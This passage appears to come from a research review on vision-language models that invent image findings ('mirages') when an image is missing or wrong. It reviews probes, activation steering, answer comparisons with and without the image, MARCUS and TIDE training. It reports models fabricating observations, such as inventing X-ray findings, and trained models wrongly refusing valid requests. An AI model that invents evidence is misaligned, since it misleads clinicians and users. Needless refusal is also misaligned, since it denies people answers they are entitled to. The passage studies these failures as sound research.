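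A probe could also predict the label from the question alone, for example by learning that questions about pneumonia tend to produce mirages. To reduce this risk, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another to a non-mirage-like one, they kept one reply of each kind as a contrastive pair, with the same image and nearly the same question.

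### What the probes found

The main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and three benchmarks. The researchers probed four sites in the language model:

- the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results
- the output of each layer's MLP, a small network that processes every token separately
- the output of individual attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens
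- the combined output after attention

They found no signal in the vision encoder or the projector. This is unsurprising for the contrastive pairs, because both replies in a pair are about the same image, and these components process the image before the model combines it with the question.

The main probes averaged activations over the model's reply, so they could have picked up its wording. As a control, the researchers trained a simple Naive Bayes classifier using only the presence of words and two-word phrases in the reply. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on contrastive pairs from the residual stream. Guessing would score 50%.

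| Model | Benchmark | Text control | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

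The linear probe beat the text control in all six rows, but sometimes by only one to three points. The paper claims that this holds at every site, but for Ovis on MedXpertQA, the linear probe on MLP outputs scored 63.3%, below the control's 66.7%. That comparison is very uncertain because the training set had only 18 examples. When the researchers trained on all labelled replies instead of contrastive pairs, the text control beat the linear probe on the residual stream for both models on every benchmark. Those probes could therefore have relied entirely on wording.

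The results for attention may also be too high because the researchers reported the best test accuracy among all the attention outputs, and the best of many results is partly luck. If 1,000 classifiers each guessed at random on 100 balanced examples, the top score would probably be about 66%. The researchers averaged over several splits of the data, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

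The difference probe classifies the activations with the image minus those without it. It looks far more accurate, but its labels also come from comparing those two runs. If the activations without the image came from a reply such as "I cannot see an image", the probe could do well just by detecting that reply. Its accuracy would then show only that it can reproduce the labelling rule, not that it can detect whether the model used the image.

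### Two proposed kinds of mirage

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages have two causes. One is a spurious image, where the model builds a false visual representation and answers from it. The other is textual bias, where the model answers from patterns in the text without forming such a representation. If this is right, removing textual clues from benchmarks and training data would help with textual bias but probably not with spurious images.

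The main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues to the answer. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that VQA-RAD mirages mostly involve spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix both kinds of mirage, which makes them harder for one probe to separate.

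They also measured how much the question text helps a model find the right answer, using a quantity they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means the question makes the right answer more likely. The average for Ovis was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, 1.20 corresponds to a probability about 3.3 times as high. VQA-RAD questions usually made the right answer less likely.

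This fits the proposal but doesn't show that any model forms a false internal image. The benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format, which could affect the probes. If mixing two kinds of mirage made the probes less accurate, training them on only image-dependent or only text-answerable questions should have helped. In a further test, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%, which counts against the proposal. The researchers respond that people and models may need the image for different questions. They describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis.

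### What a readable signal does not prove

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to the label, but not that the model uses this information or that the information caused the mirage. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Mirage Probes* did not do this, and it acknowledges that its central finding is a correlation.

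A probe can also rely on a shortcut. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in related detectors that apply fixed formulas to a model's activations or attention to find invented objects in image captions. Models tend to invent more objects towards the end of a caption. Across six VLMs, scoring each object by its position alone gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best of the five internal detectors.

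The researchers tested whether the detectors relied on position by deleting the sentences before an object and measuring how the object's score changed. They then replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their content but kept the object's position about the same. For the two detectors based on attention, position explained about 93% and 98% of the change in score. In another setting, where invented objects appeared earlier, detectors that depended on position performed at nearly chance level.

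A probe for absent images could probably reach perfect accuracy through an even simpler shortcut, detecting that there are no patch tokens. Counting the attachments would reveal the same thing without a probe.

### The gap between knowing and abstaining

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) studies models that answer a question even when their activations indicate that it is unanswerable. Its benchmark, VAD-R, contains 1,852 questions about quantities, text, visible attributes and positions in ordinary photographs. Half of the questions are unanswerable because the photograph lacks the necessary detail, for example when something blocks the view.

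In VAD-R, the model has a relevant photograph and must judge whether it shows enough to answer the question. Success on this test doesn't establish that a model will notice a missing image. A model might recognise that a licence plate is too blurred to read and still invent a plate number when the upload fails.

He and Chen took unusual care to remove shortcuts. They had found that a classifier using only the text could correctly label 90% of the flawed questions and their sound counterparts in MM-UPD, the benchmark used to test CLIP-UP. For VAD-R, they trained a similar classifier on candidate questions and kept roughly the third that were hardest for it to classify. On the finished test set, a text-only classifier scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing. A person who checked 100 of the test questions confirmed 93 of the labels.

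The researchers then compared two prompts. The direct answering prompt gave the model only the image and the question. The explicit judgment prompt asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image.

| Models | Prompt | Answerable questions treated as answerable | Unanswerable questions treated as unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open models | Direct answering | 100.0% | 11.4% |
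| 8 open models | Explicit judgment | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 3 closed models | Direct answering | 98.0% | 16.3% |
| 3 closed models | Explicit judgment | 68.4% | 94.9% |

Models recognised far more unanswerable questions when asked whether questions were answerable, but they also rejected 23% to 32% of the answerable ones. These error rates may be higher than on ordinary questions, because the filter tended to select answerable questions that sounded unanswerable and unanswerable ones that sounded answerable.

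Part of the gap may come from a change in the threshold for declining. If the open models' internal scores followed bell curves of equal spread, models with this level of accuracy could decline 11.4% of unanswerable questions while refusing only about 0.3% of answerable ones. This is close to how the open models behaved under direct answering. The closed models refused more answerable questions than expected from this calculation. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answers so heavily that models answer even when their activations indicate insufficient evidence.

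To look for that information, they averaged the activations for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, then scored each question by its position along the line between the two averages. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores from direct answering had an AUROC of 0.947 at the best layer. When they used the line found with the explicit-judgment prompt instead, the AUROC was still 0.940. The information was therefore present in much the same form even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

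### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen developed Rep2Act to make the model act on this information. The model has to choose A (answerable) or U (unanswerable) before it writes an explanation and a reply. The choice combines two estimates of the probability of A. One comes from a small classifier that reads the later layers, and the other comes from the model's own scores for the tokens A and U. The main version averages the two and chooses A if the result is at least 50%.

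Training first fits the small classifier while the VLM stays unchanged. It then trains the classifier together with small added modules in the VLM. Besides the usual loss for producing the right text and a loss for the classifier, it uses two special losses:

- **The margin loss** requires the score of the correct token to exceed the other by a set amount. If that amount is 2 and the scores are 1.5 for A and 1.0 for U on an unanswerable question, the loss is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. It reaches zero once U leads by 2.
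- **The route-contrastive loss** makes the correct explanation and reply more likely after the correct token than after the wrong one. This discourages the model from choosing U and then answering anyway.

On the 300 test questions, the share that the model rightly attempted or declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B version. Any attempt at an answerable question counts as correct, even if the answer is wrong. The 3B model scored 73.0% without the two special losses and about 78% with either one alone. Accuracy on three ordinary visual benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point.

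LVLM-LP, a simpler probe, classified the questions nearly as well as Rep2Act, reaching 87.3% with the 7B model compared with 88.3%. It reads the scores a model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. LVLM-LP did worse at explaining its refusals. With the 3B model, only 26% of its responses had correct content, because it inserted a fixed refusal and left the unmodified model to generate its own reason.

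More seriously, Rep2Act hardly worked on other kinds of unanswerable question. The 3B version classified 54.2% of questions correctly on TUBench, which includes altered tables and geometry problems, and 55.4% on UNK-VQA, which alters images or questions. Roughly half the questions in each benchmark are unanswerable, so these scores are barely better than guessing, although He and Chen emphasise that Rep2Act beats other small models and, on one TUBench measure, GPT-4o. The signal it learned from VAD-R doesn't cover every kind of missing evidence, and without a direct test there is little reason to expect it to cover absent images.

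### Changing the activations with Dr. No

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations to make it decline more often. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each list of activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. For their main model, LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, the autoencoder converts 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features.

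To find features related to declining, the researchers built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images, each with an "Unanswerable" option. One fifth were answerable. The rest had a different image, asked about an absent object, contained a false premise or lacked the right option. The researchers kept only the examples the model handled correctly, then looked for features that were much more active when the model declined (abstention features) or when it answered (commitment features).

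One feature at layer 24 separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The feature may represent the model's upcoming choice of "Unanswerable" rather than missing evidence, because the model went on to choose that answer in every example in the first group.

Each feature has a direction in the original activations. Dr. No adds the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracts those of the top three commitment features. It makes this change at one layer, to the activations of every image and text token in the prompt but not those of generated tokens.

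The strength of the change depends on a gate:

g = σ((u − τ) ÷ T)

Here u is the average activity of the abstention features for the current request. The researchers set τ halfway between the average values of u for declined and answered examples, and T to a quarter of the distance between them. A typical declined example therefore gets σ(2), or 88% of the full change, and a typical answered one gets σ(−2), or 12%. The gate limits the change on valid requests, but as a result Dr. No mainly strengthens an existing signal. If a missing image doesn't activate these features, the gate will suppress most of the change.

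The table compares Dr. No with other methods on UNK-VQA and on the part of MM-UPD where the question does not fit the image. The self-check asks the model whether its own answer is correct and rejects answers with low scores. Dense steering changes the activations without using the autoencoder's features.

| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable, correct | UNK-VQA: unanswerable, declined | MM-UPD: answerable, correct | MM-UPD: mismatched, declined |
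|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Prompt to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 63.0% | 97.1% |
| Self-check | 30.4% | 48.5% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 75.1% | 84.6% |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No declined 17 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by 6 points, a loss of about one in six of the model's correct answers. The trade-off was better on mismatched images, where it gained 6.5 points on unanswerable questions and lost 1.2 on answerable ones. When the correct answer was missing from the options, it did worse than several simpler methods, including prompting the model to abstain.

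These results are stronger causal evidence than a probe can give, because changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. They give less support to the claim that the particular features matter, because dense steering did nearly as well on UNK-VQA. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies was 38.2% for dense steering and 38.7% for Dr. No.

The method added only about 1% to running time in a small test. But it needs the model's weights and an autoencoder trained for that model. The researchers also chose different layers and strengths for the two benchmarks. The visual tests always included an image and an explicit option to decline, so they don't show whether Dr. No would stop a model from inventing an X-ray after a failed upload.

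## Comparing answers with and without the image

Probes need access to the model's weights, but a developer can check for image use in any model, including a closed one, by asking the same question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* compared answers in this way to label its examples, and B-Clean does something similar to clean benchmarks. An application could make the comparison before it releases an answer:

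1. Send the image and the question, and record the answer.
2. Send the same question with the image removed or replaced.
3. Measure how much the two answers differ.
4. Withhold the first answer if the difference is too small.

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers with and without the image as a diagnostic. They argue that a system whose answers stay the same is not basing them on the image.

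### Measuring the difference

A single pair of answers can differ by chance, so it is better to compare the probabilities of all possible answers. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, v) = Σₐ p(a | q, v) log₂ [p(a | q, v) ÷ p(a | q, ∅)]

The first probability is that of answer a with image v, the second is that of the same answer without the image, and the sum covers all possible answers. D is zero if the image changes no probability, and it grows as the image raises the probability of answers that would be unlikely without it. The application releases the answer if D exceeds a threshold.

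If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average of D over the images that normally accompany a question equals the information those images add about its answer. By Proposition 1, this quantity limits how much training can gain from using images. D can be much lower than this average for an individual image, even if the model reads it perfectly.

### A correct reading that changes almost nothing

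Suppose a model is asked "Is there a pneumothorax?" (a collapsed lung) without an X-ray and gives "no" a probability of 95%. The table shows invented probabilities for two correct readings.

| | No image | Normal X-ray | X-ray with a pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no" | 95% | 99% | 10% |
| Probability of "yes" | 5% | 1% | 90% |
| Divergence from the answer without an image | – | 0.04 bits | 3.43 bits |

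The model read both X-rays, but the normal one barely changed its answer because "no" was already likely. Even if the model became certain of "no", the divergence would be only 0.07 bits. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the system would withhold every confident "no" but release a "no" that the model considered only 80% likely, because that answer has a divergence of 0.20 bits. If 95% of patients had no pneumothorax, a model that read every X-ray perfectly would have 95% of its answers withheld.

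A lower threshold could separate 0.04 from zero if the API reported exact probabilities. If it returns only text, the developer has to estimate them from repeated answers. Telling 99% from 95% reliably takes roughly 280 answers in each condition, by the usual statistical standards. If the developer compared only one answer from each condition, both would usually be "no" and the system would withhold a correct reading.

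### Swapping and hiding parts of chest X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether ordinary correct answers depend on the image. The researchers tested eight systems with public weights on 2,548 yes/no questions. Five were VLMs, and two were language models that received only the question. The eighth, RAD-DINO, was a vision-only reference that fed features from an image encoder into a simple classifier for each finding.

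The researchers kept each question fixed and changed the X-ray. They replaced it with another patient's X-ray that had the same or the opposite label for the finding in question. They also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding, or a region of equal size elsewhere. Finally, they removed the X-ray or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

The table shows how often originally correct answers changed. The swaps cover the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, and the last two columns cover the 452 of those with a marked region. In the last column, the blacked-out region was usually the mirror image of the marked one, on the other side of the chest.

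| System | Another X-ray, same label | Another X-ray, opposite label | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (vision only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |

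LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes did not depend on whether the finding was present. (Its figures for hidden regions come from only 25 correct answers.) The other three VLMs used the image, since their answers changed much more often when the label reversed. The models fell into the same groups when the researchers repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays.

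Even these three VLMs kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label. A model can keep its answer because it ignores the image or because it misreads the new X-ray, so this result doesn't show that the VLMs ignored the image in all of those cases. RAD-DINO computes every answer from the image, yet it kept 40.5% of its correct answers after the same swap.

Hiding the marked region has a similar limitation. RAD-DINO changed only 6.3% of its answers, which suggests that it relies on features spread across the X-ray. Some findings also had more than one marked region, and the researchers hid only one at a time. These results are therefore better evidence of which parts of an image a model uses than of whether it uses the image at all.

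Accuracy was a poor measure of whether a model used the image. MedGemma-27B-text, one of the two text-only models, scored 55.3% across all the questions, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on the questions with marked regions, but the correct answer to all of those was "yes", and it answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the questions that required the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) was 10.4 percentage points higher than the text-only model's.

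The version of the study that Lotfinia and colleagues released in June 2026 included GPT-5 and reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. The current version drops GPT-5, so it no longer covers a closed frontier model, and it reports a clear human advantage. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

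### What a run-time test would have withheld

Lotfinia and colleagues measured how often models repeated their correct answers when they received no X-ray. Qwen3-VL repeated 64.3% of its correct answers, and MedGemma-1.5-4B repeated 42.4%. The study did not test a gate, but one that withheld every unchanged answer would have withheld all of these correct answers.

Many of those answers probably did depend on the X-ray. Qwen3-VL repeated 64.3% of its correct answers without an image, and it changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. These shares add up to 112.7%, so at least 12.7% of its correct answers must be in both groups. The test would have withheld those answers even though a different X-ray changed them.

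The problem from the pneumothorax example becomes almost total when noise replaces the X-ray. Whenever Gemma, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered a question about a finding with the noise image, their answer was "no". A comparison with noise would therefore have released all their "yes" answers and withheld all their "no" answers. Correct "no" answers made up 25% to 41% of their correct answers under the noise and cat conditions.

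The test can also release answers that it should withhold. Gemma refused to answer any question about a finding when it received no image. A refusal differs from any answer, so a simple comparison would have treated all of Gemma's answers as dependent on the image, including the 46% of correct answers that did not change when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label. A developer could avoid this by comparing the model's answer with its answer for a different X-ray.

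An irrelevant image can also change an answer, so the comparison can't show whether the model received the right image. Qwen3-VL said "yes" to 30.5% of questions about a finding when it received no image, but "no" to all of them when it received the cat photograph. For that 30.5%, the test would have released a negative finding because the answer changed. Another patient's X-ray could pass in the same way.

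Replies to open-ended questions can also differ by chance. A model that invents a licence plate number twice may well invent two different numbers. A reply given with the image would then differ greatly from one given without it, even if the model used nothing from the image. The developer needs several replies from each condition to tell the image's effect from random variation.

### Why consistent answers can be consistently invented

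Some cheaper-looking methods compare only answers generated with the supplied image. Semantic entropy is one example. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.49 bits. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is unsure. A related method rewords the question and checks whether the answers agree.

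Neither method can show that the answers came from the image. Miah and colleagues point out that a model's confidence in its answer is not evidence that the image supports the question.

An answer invented from the text alone can be as stable as a real observation. If a model without an X-ray gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 95%, ten independent samples will all be "no" 60% of the time. Rewording the question rarely changes this, because the new wording still names the same finding and suggests the same likely answer. In an extreme case, LLaVA-Med-7B always answered "yes" to the chest X-ray questions, so it would look perfectly consistent.

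Valid answers can also be inconsistent, for example when the model interprets a faint shadow on an X-ray in several ways. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, but not why they agree or disagree. Querying the model without the image tests one possible cause, the text.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this either. In the chest X-ray study, the models that used the image were no more confident when their correct answers depended on the marked region than when they didn't.

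### MARCUS

*MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that combines rephrased questions with an image-free query. The system interprets three heart tests: electrocardiograms (ECGs), echocardiograms (ultrasound) and cardiac magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Each test has its own expert model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters. A separate program, the orchestrator, splits a clinical question into parts, sends them to the relevant models and combines the replies.

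The project's code page, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes three checks:

1. The orchestrator rephrases each question three times, sends the versions to the expert separately and compares the meanings of the replies.
2. It sends the question without the image. If the expert gives a similarly confident answer, the orchestrator flags a possible mirage.
3. It computes a confidence score from the agreement between the rephrased versions and the difference between the answers with and without the image. If the score is low, the system declines or adds a warning.

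The orchestrator can also compare results from the three tests. If the echocardiogram expert reports a weak heart muscle and the MRI expert reports normal function, at least one of them may be wrong. This check needs more than one test from the same patient. Agreement is weaker evidence if both experts could have guessed the finding from the question.

An expert that always invents the same finding would get full marks for agreement and none for the effect of the image. If the score is an average of the two, the high mark for agreement could partly make up for the image having no effect. A stricter rule would require an answer to pass both checks.

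Asadi and colleagues say that these checks reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual experts did produce mirages. AshleyLab also reports 0%, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. In their abstract, O'Sullivan and colleagues claim only "resistance to mirage reasoning". Six of the eight people who wrote *Mirage* also co-wrote the MARCUS paper, so these are not independent endorsements.

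Neither AshleyLab's description nor the claim in *Mirage* comes with the details needed to judge the zero:

- **The number of cases.** With no mirages in 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%. With none in 20, it could be about 14%.
- **The judge.** The project uses GPT-4o to grade ordinary answers, but AshleyLab does not say whether it also identified the mirages. Its definition of mirage reasoning refers to plausible but incorrect findings, which could leave out invented findings that happen to be right.
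- **The false-abstention rate.** A system that declined every question would also have a mirage rate of zero.
- **An ablation.** Researchers would need to remove one check at a time to show which of them prevents the mirages.

If the test inputs contained no images, the second check would have compared two nearly identical requests, so a result of zero would be unsurprising.

The claim about accuracy also has a problem. AshleyLab tells users to run B-Clean before reproducing the published results, and says that B-Clean kept 60% of the questions. The example command runs it with MARCUS's own ECG expert. That expert answered every remaining question wrong without the image, so a correct answer with the image must differ from its image-free answer. This filtering removes the cases in which the comparison is most likely to withhold a correct answer, including normal results that the expert could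 have guessed. Those cases would still occur among hospital patients.

Training could also have contributed to the result. AshleyLab says that the last training stage, which rewards correct answers to multiple-choice questions, makes mirages less common. But a model can earn that reward by guessing from the text. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports that similar training raised accuracy on medical questions while making models rely less on the image. Without an ablation, it is unclear whether this stage helped MARCUS, hurt it or made no difference.

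MARCUS is a sensible design for combining several weak signals, but its reported zero is not yet a good reason to expect the same result from other systems. A convincing test would include absent, blank and wrong images along with a realistic share of normal results, and would report how many valid requests the system refused.

### The cost in extra calls

The simplest comparison calls the model twice. A second call of the same length adds 100% to the VLM's running time, compared with about 6% for the full detector that Miah and colleagues built. Running the calls in parallel would reduce the wait but not the total computation. The image-free call may need somewhat less computation because it has no patch tokens.

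More thorough methods need more model calls. Semantic entropy with ten samples needs ten. MARCUS calls each expert at least four times per question, three times with rephrased versions and once without the image. A question that involves all three experts therefore takes at least 12 calls, compared with three if each expert answered once. The orchestrator needs further computation to rephrase the question and compare the replies.

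An application with standard questions can do much of this work in advance. The image-free answer depends only on the model, the prompt and the question, so a hospital that always asks "Is there a pneumothorax?" can sample it several hundred times and store the probabilities. It could also test the question on X-rays with known findings to see whether the model's answers follow the image. If the model answers "no" for all of them, the hospital should not use it for that question. If the answers follow the findings, the hospital has some grounds for releasing a "no" that matches the image-free answer, provided other checks confirm that the right X-ray arrived.

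## Training models to decline

A developer with access to a model's weights can train it to decline when the image is missing or wrong. This adds little cost once the model is in use, whereas extra model calls add to the cost of every request. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline with a method called TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). OpenAI used rewards instead of written refusals to train GPT-5 to indicate when an input is missing.

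### Stage 1: contrasting right and wrong images

The theory behind the first stage of TIDE starts from how much an image raises the probability of an answer. Ahmed and colleagues call this the evidence advantage:

A(v, q, a) = log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, ∅)

They then take one question with its correct answer, the right image v₀ and several wrong images, K images in all. The loss is the average over such examples of

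−log [exp A(v₀, q, a) ÷ Σₖ exp A(vₖ, q, a)]

This works like CLIP's multiple-choice training, except that the model's probability for the correct answer measures how well each image fits. Suppose the right image makes the correct answer eight times as likely as it would be without an image, and four wrong images leave its probability unchanged. The fraction is then 8 ÷ (8 + 4), or 67%, and the loss is 0.58 bits. For a model that ignores images, all five fit equally well, so the fraction is 20% and the loss is 2.32 bits.

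Under ordinary training, a model that ignores images can come close to the lowest possible loss (Proposition 1). Once training adds the contrast, such a model cannot be optimal as long as the images carry some information about the answers (Theorem 1).

However, the theorem doesn't cover the loss that the researchers used in their main experiments. That loss never reads the answer. It compares the model's internal representation of the question with those of five candidate images (or sets of images), using cosine similarity s and a temperature of 0.2:

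−log [exp(s(v₀, q) ÷ 0.2) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(vₖ, q) ÷ 0.2)]

Stage 1 trains only the projector with this loss and leaves the language model unchanged. The projector could learn to match images to questions perfectly while the language model still did not use the images, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

In a preliminary study, the researchers trained a model on the contrast from the theorem, but its mirage rate stayed near the original level. The probability of the answer without an image is the same for all five candidates, so it cancels out of the contrast's fraction, and training does not affect what the model does when it has no valid image.

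### Stage 2: supplying the missing cases

Stage 2 adds those cases to the training data. Each question appears four times, with its valid image, a black image, an in-domain wrong image and an out-of-domain wrong image. The target for the valid image is the correct answer a. For the black image, it is a refusal d₁ saying that the image is blank. For both wrong images, it is a refusal d₂ saying that the image does not show what the question asks about. The loss is the average of the four ordinary losses:

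¼ [−log p(a | q, valid) − log p(d₁ | q, black) − log p(d₂ | q, in-domain) − log p(d₂ | q, out-of-domain)]

The researchers made 12,000 examples from 3,000 questions. They froze the model's original weights and trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in the language model's attention layers.

The question is worded identically in all four examples, so the wording cannot reveal which response is right. A model that ignored the image could do no better than assign a probability of one quarter to the answer, one quarter to d₁ and one half to d₂. This would add 1.5 bits of loss per question, not counting any loss on the content of the answer. In the earlier fracture example, ignoring the X-rays added at most 0.47 bits. Stage 2 therefore trains the model much more strongly to use the image, provided that the image shows which response is right.

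### Results on ten models

The researchers grouped questions that shared an image or had identical wording, and assigned each whole group to training, development or testing. The final test had 1,000 questions, each with the same four kinds of input. The researchers trained ten base models with the same settings and repeated the training for three of them with different random seeds, for 15 configurations in total.

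The mirage rate on invalid inputs fell in every configuration, from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on out-of-domain wrong images | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on in-domain wrong images | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstentions on valid images | 2.6% | 14.8% |

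TIDE almost eliminated mirages on black images but removed only about a third of those on wrong images from the same domain. All 15 configurations had their lowest mirage rate on black images and their highest on wrong images from the same domain.

The training targets may partly explain this, because they require an answer for the patient's own X-ray and a refusal for someone else's. If the two can't be told apart from the pixels, the model can avoid mirages only by also declining more valid requests. Ahmed and colleagues found that mirages persisted mainly in the chest X-ray domains, where images look most alike, but that similarity was a weaker predictor of mirages within a single domain.

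If one request in a hundred had an invalid image, in the same mix as the test, the trained Qwen model would refuse about 34 additional valid requests for every mirage it avoided, compared with about 95 with the abstention prompt.

Accuracy on valid questions hardly changed, from 47.0% before training to between 45.7% and 52.6% after it, depending on the seed. But training also taught the model to answer in the style of the benchmarks, which raises accuracy by itself and could hide a loss from the extra refusals. On the development questions, Stage 2 with all four kinds of input reached 51.8%, compared with 56.2% after training on valid examples alone, so the extra refusals seem to have lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

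Of the 1,000 test questions, 712 were linked to material that the researchers had used in earlier development. On the other 288, the mirage rate still fell from 39.6–86.3% to 2.0–12.0%, so the earlier exposure does not explain the result. Model size made little difference after TIDE, with mirage rates of 10.5% for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 10.1% for the 72-billion version.

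### Variation between seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that behave quite differently. The four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had mirage rates of 14.4%, 5.5%, 5.8% and 12.1%, and they refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid requests. The seeds with the fewest mirages refused valid requests most often. The differences were larger for InternVL3-8B, where one seed had a mirage rate of 13.5% and refused 6.2% of valid requests, while another had a mirage rate of 2.9% and refused 44.3%.

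Most of this variation seems to come from how readily each model declines, not from how well it recognises invalid inputs. A developer can adjust that readiness without retraining by adding a constant to the model's score for the token that begins a refusal. On the development questions, Ahmed and colleagues used this adjustment to cut false abstentions for one Qwen seed from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Without the adjustment, that seed and another differed in mirage rate by 8.1 percentage points, but the difference was at most 2.7 points when the researchers matched their false-abstention rates.

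A developer who uses TIDE should therefore measure false abstentions for each trained copy and adjust that copy's threshold on separate data. A mirage rate from a single run is weak evidence of how well the method works unless the false-abstention rate is reported with it.

### Which training examples matter

To find out what drives the improvement, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the Stage 2 adapters on different sets of examples. They tested each version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 development questions.

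| Training examples | Mirages, all invalid inputs | Black | In-domain | Out-of-domain | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and in-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and out-of-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
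| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training a model to refuse one kind of invalid input only partly teaches it to refuse other kinds. A model that learned to refuse black images still produced mirages on 91.6% of wrong images. In-domain wrong images were the most useful single addition to the training data, since they also taught the model to refuse most out-of-domain ones. Training on out-of-domain images was much less effective at teaching the model to refuse in-domain ones.

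The generic refusals were a control to test whether any practice at refusing would help. The researchers kept the valid images but paired them with unanswerable questions, and trained the model to refuse. The mirage rate was then 77.3%, lower than after training on valid examples alone but well above the unmodified model's 44.7%. In two further seeds, it was between 77.3% and 80.7%.

A likely reason is that the wording of a question can show that it is unanswerable, so the model can learn to refuse such questions without checking the image. LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset that teaches models to reject false premises about valid images, did little better at 73.9%. Refusal data for missing or wrong images needs to keep the question fixed and change the image.

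The wrong images did not have to be chosen carefully. The mirage rate was 5.8% with random training images and 6.1% when the researchers picked one image from the same domain and one from another. Using the same refusal sentence for black and wrong images also made no clear difference.

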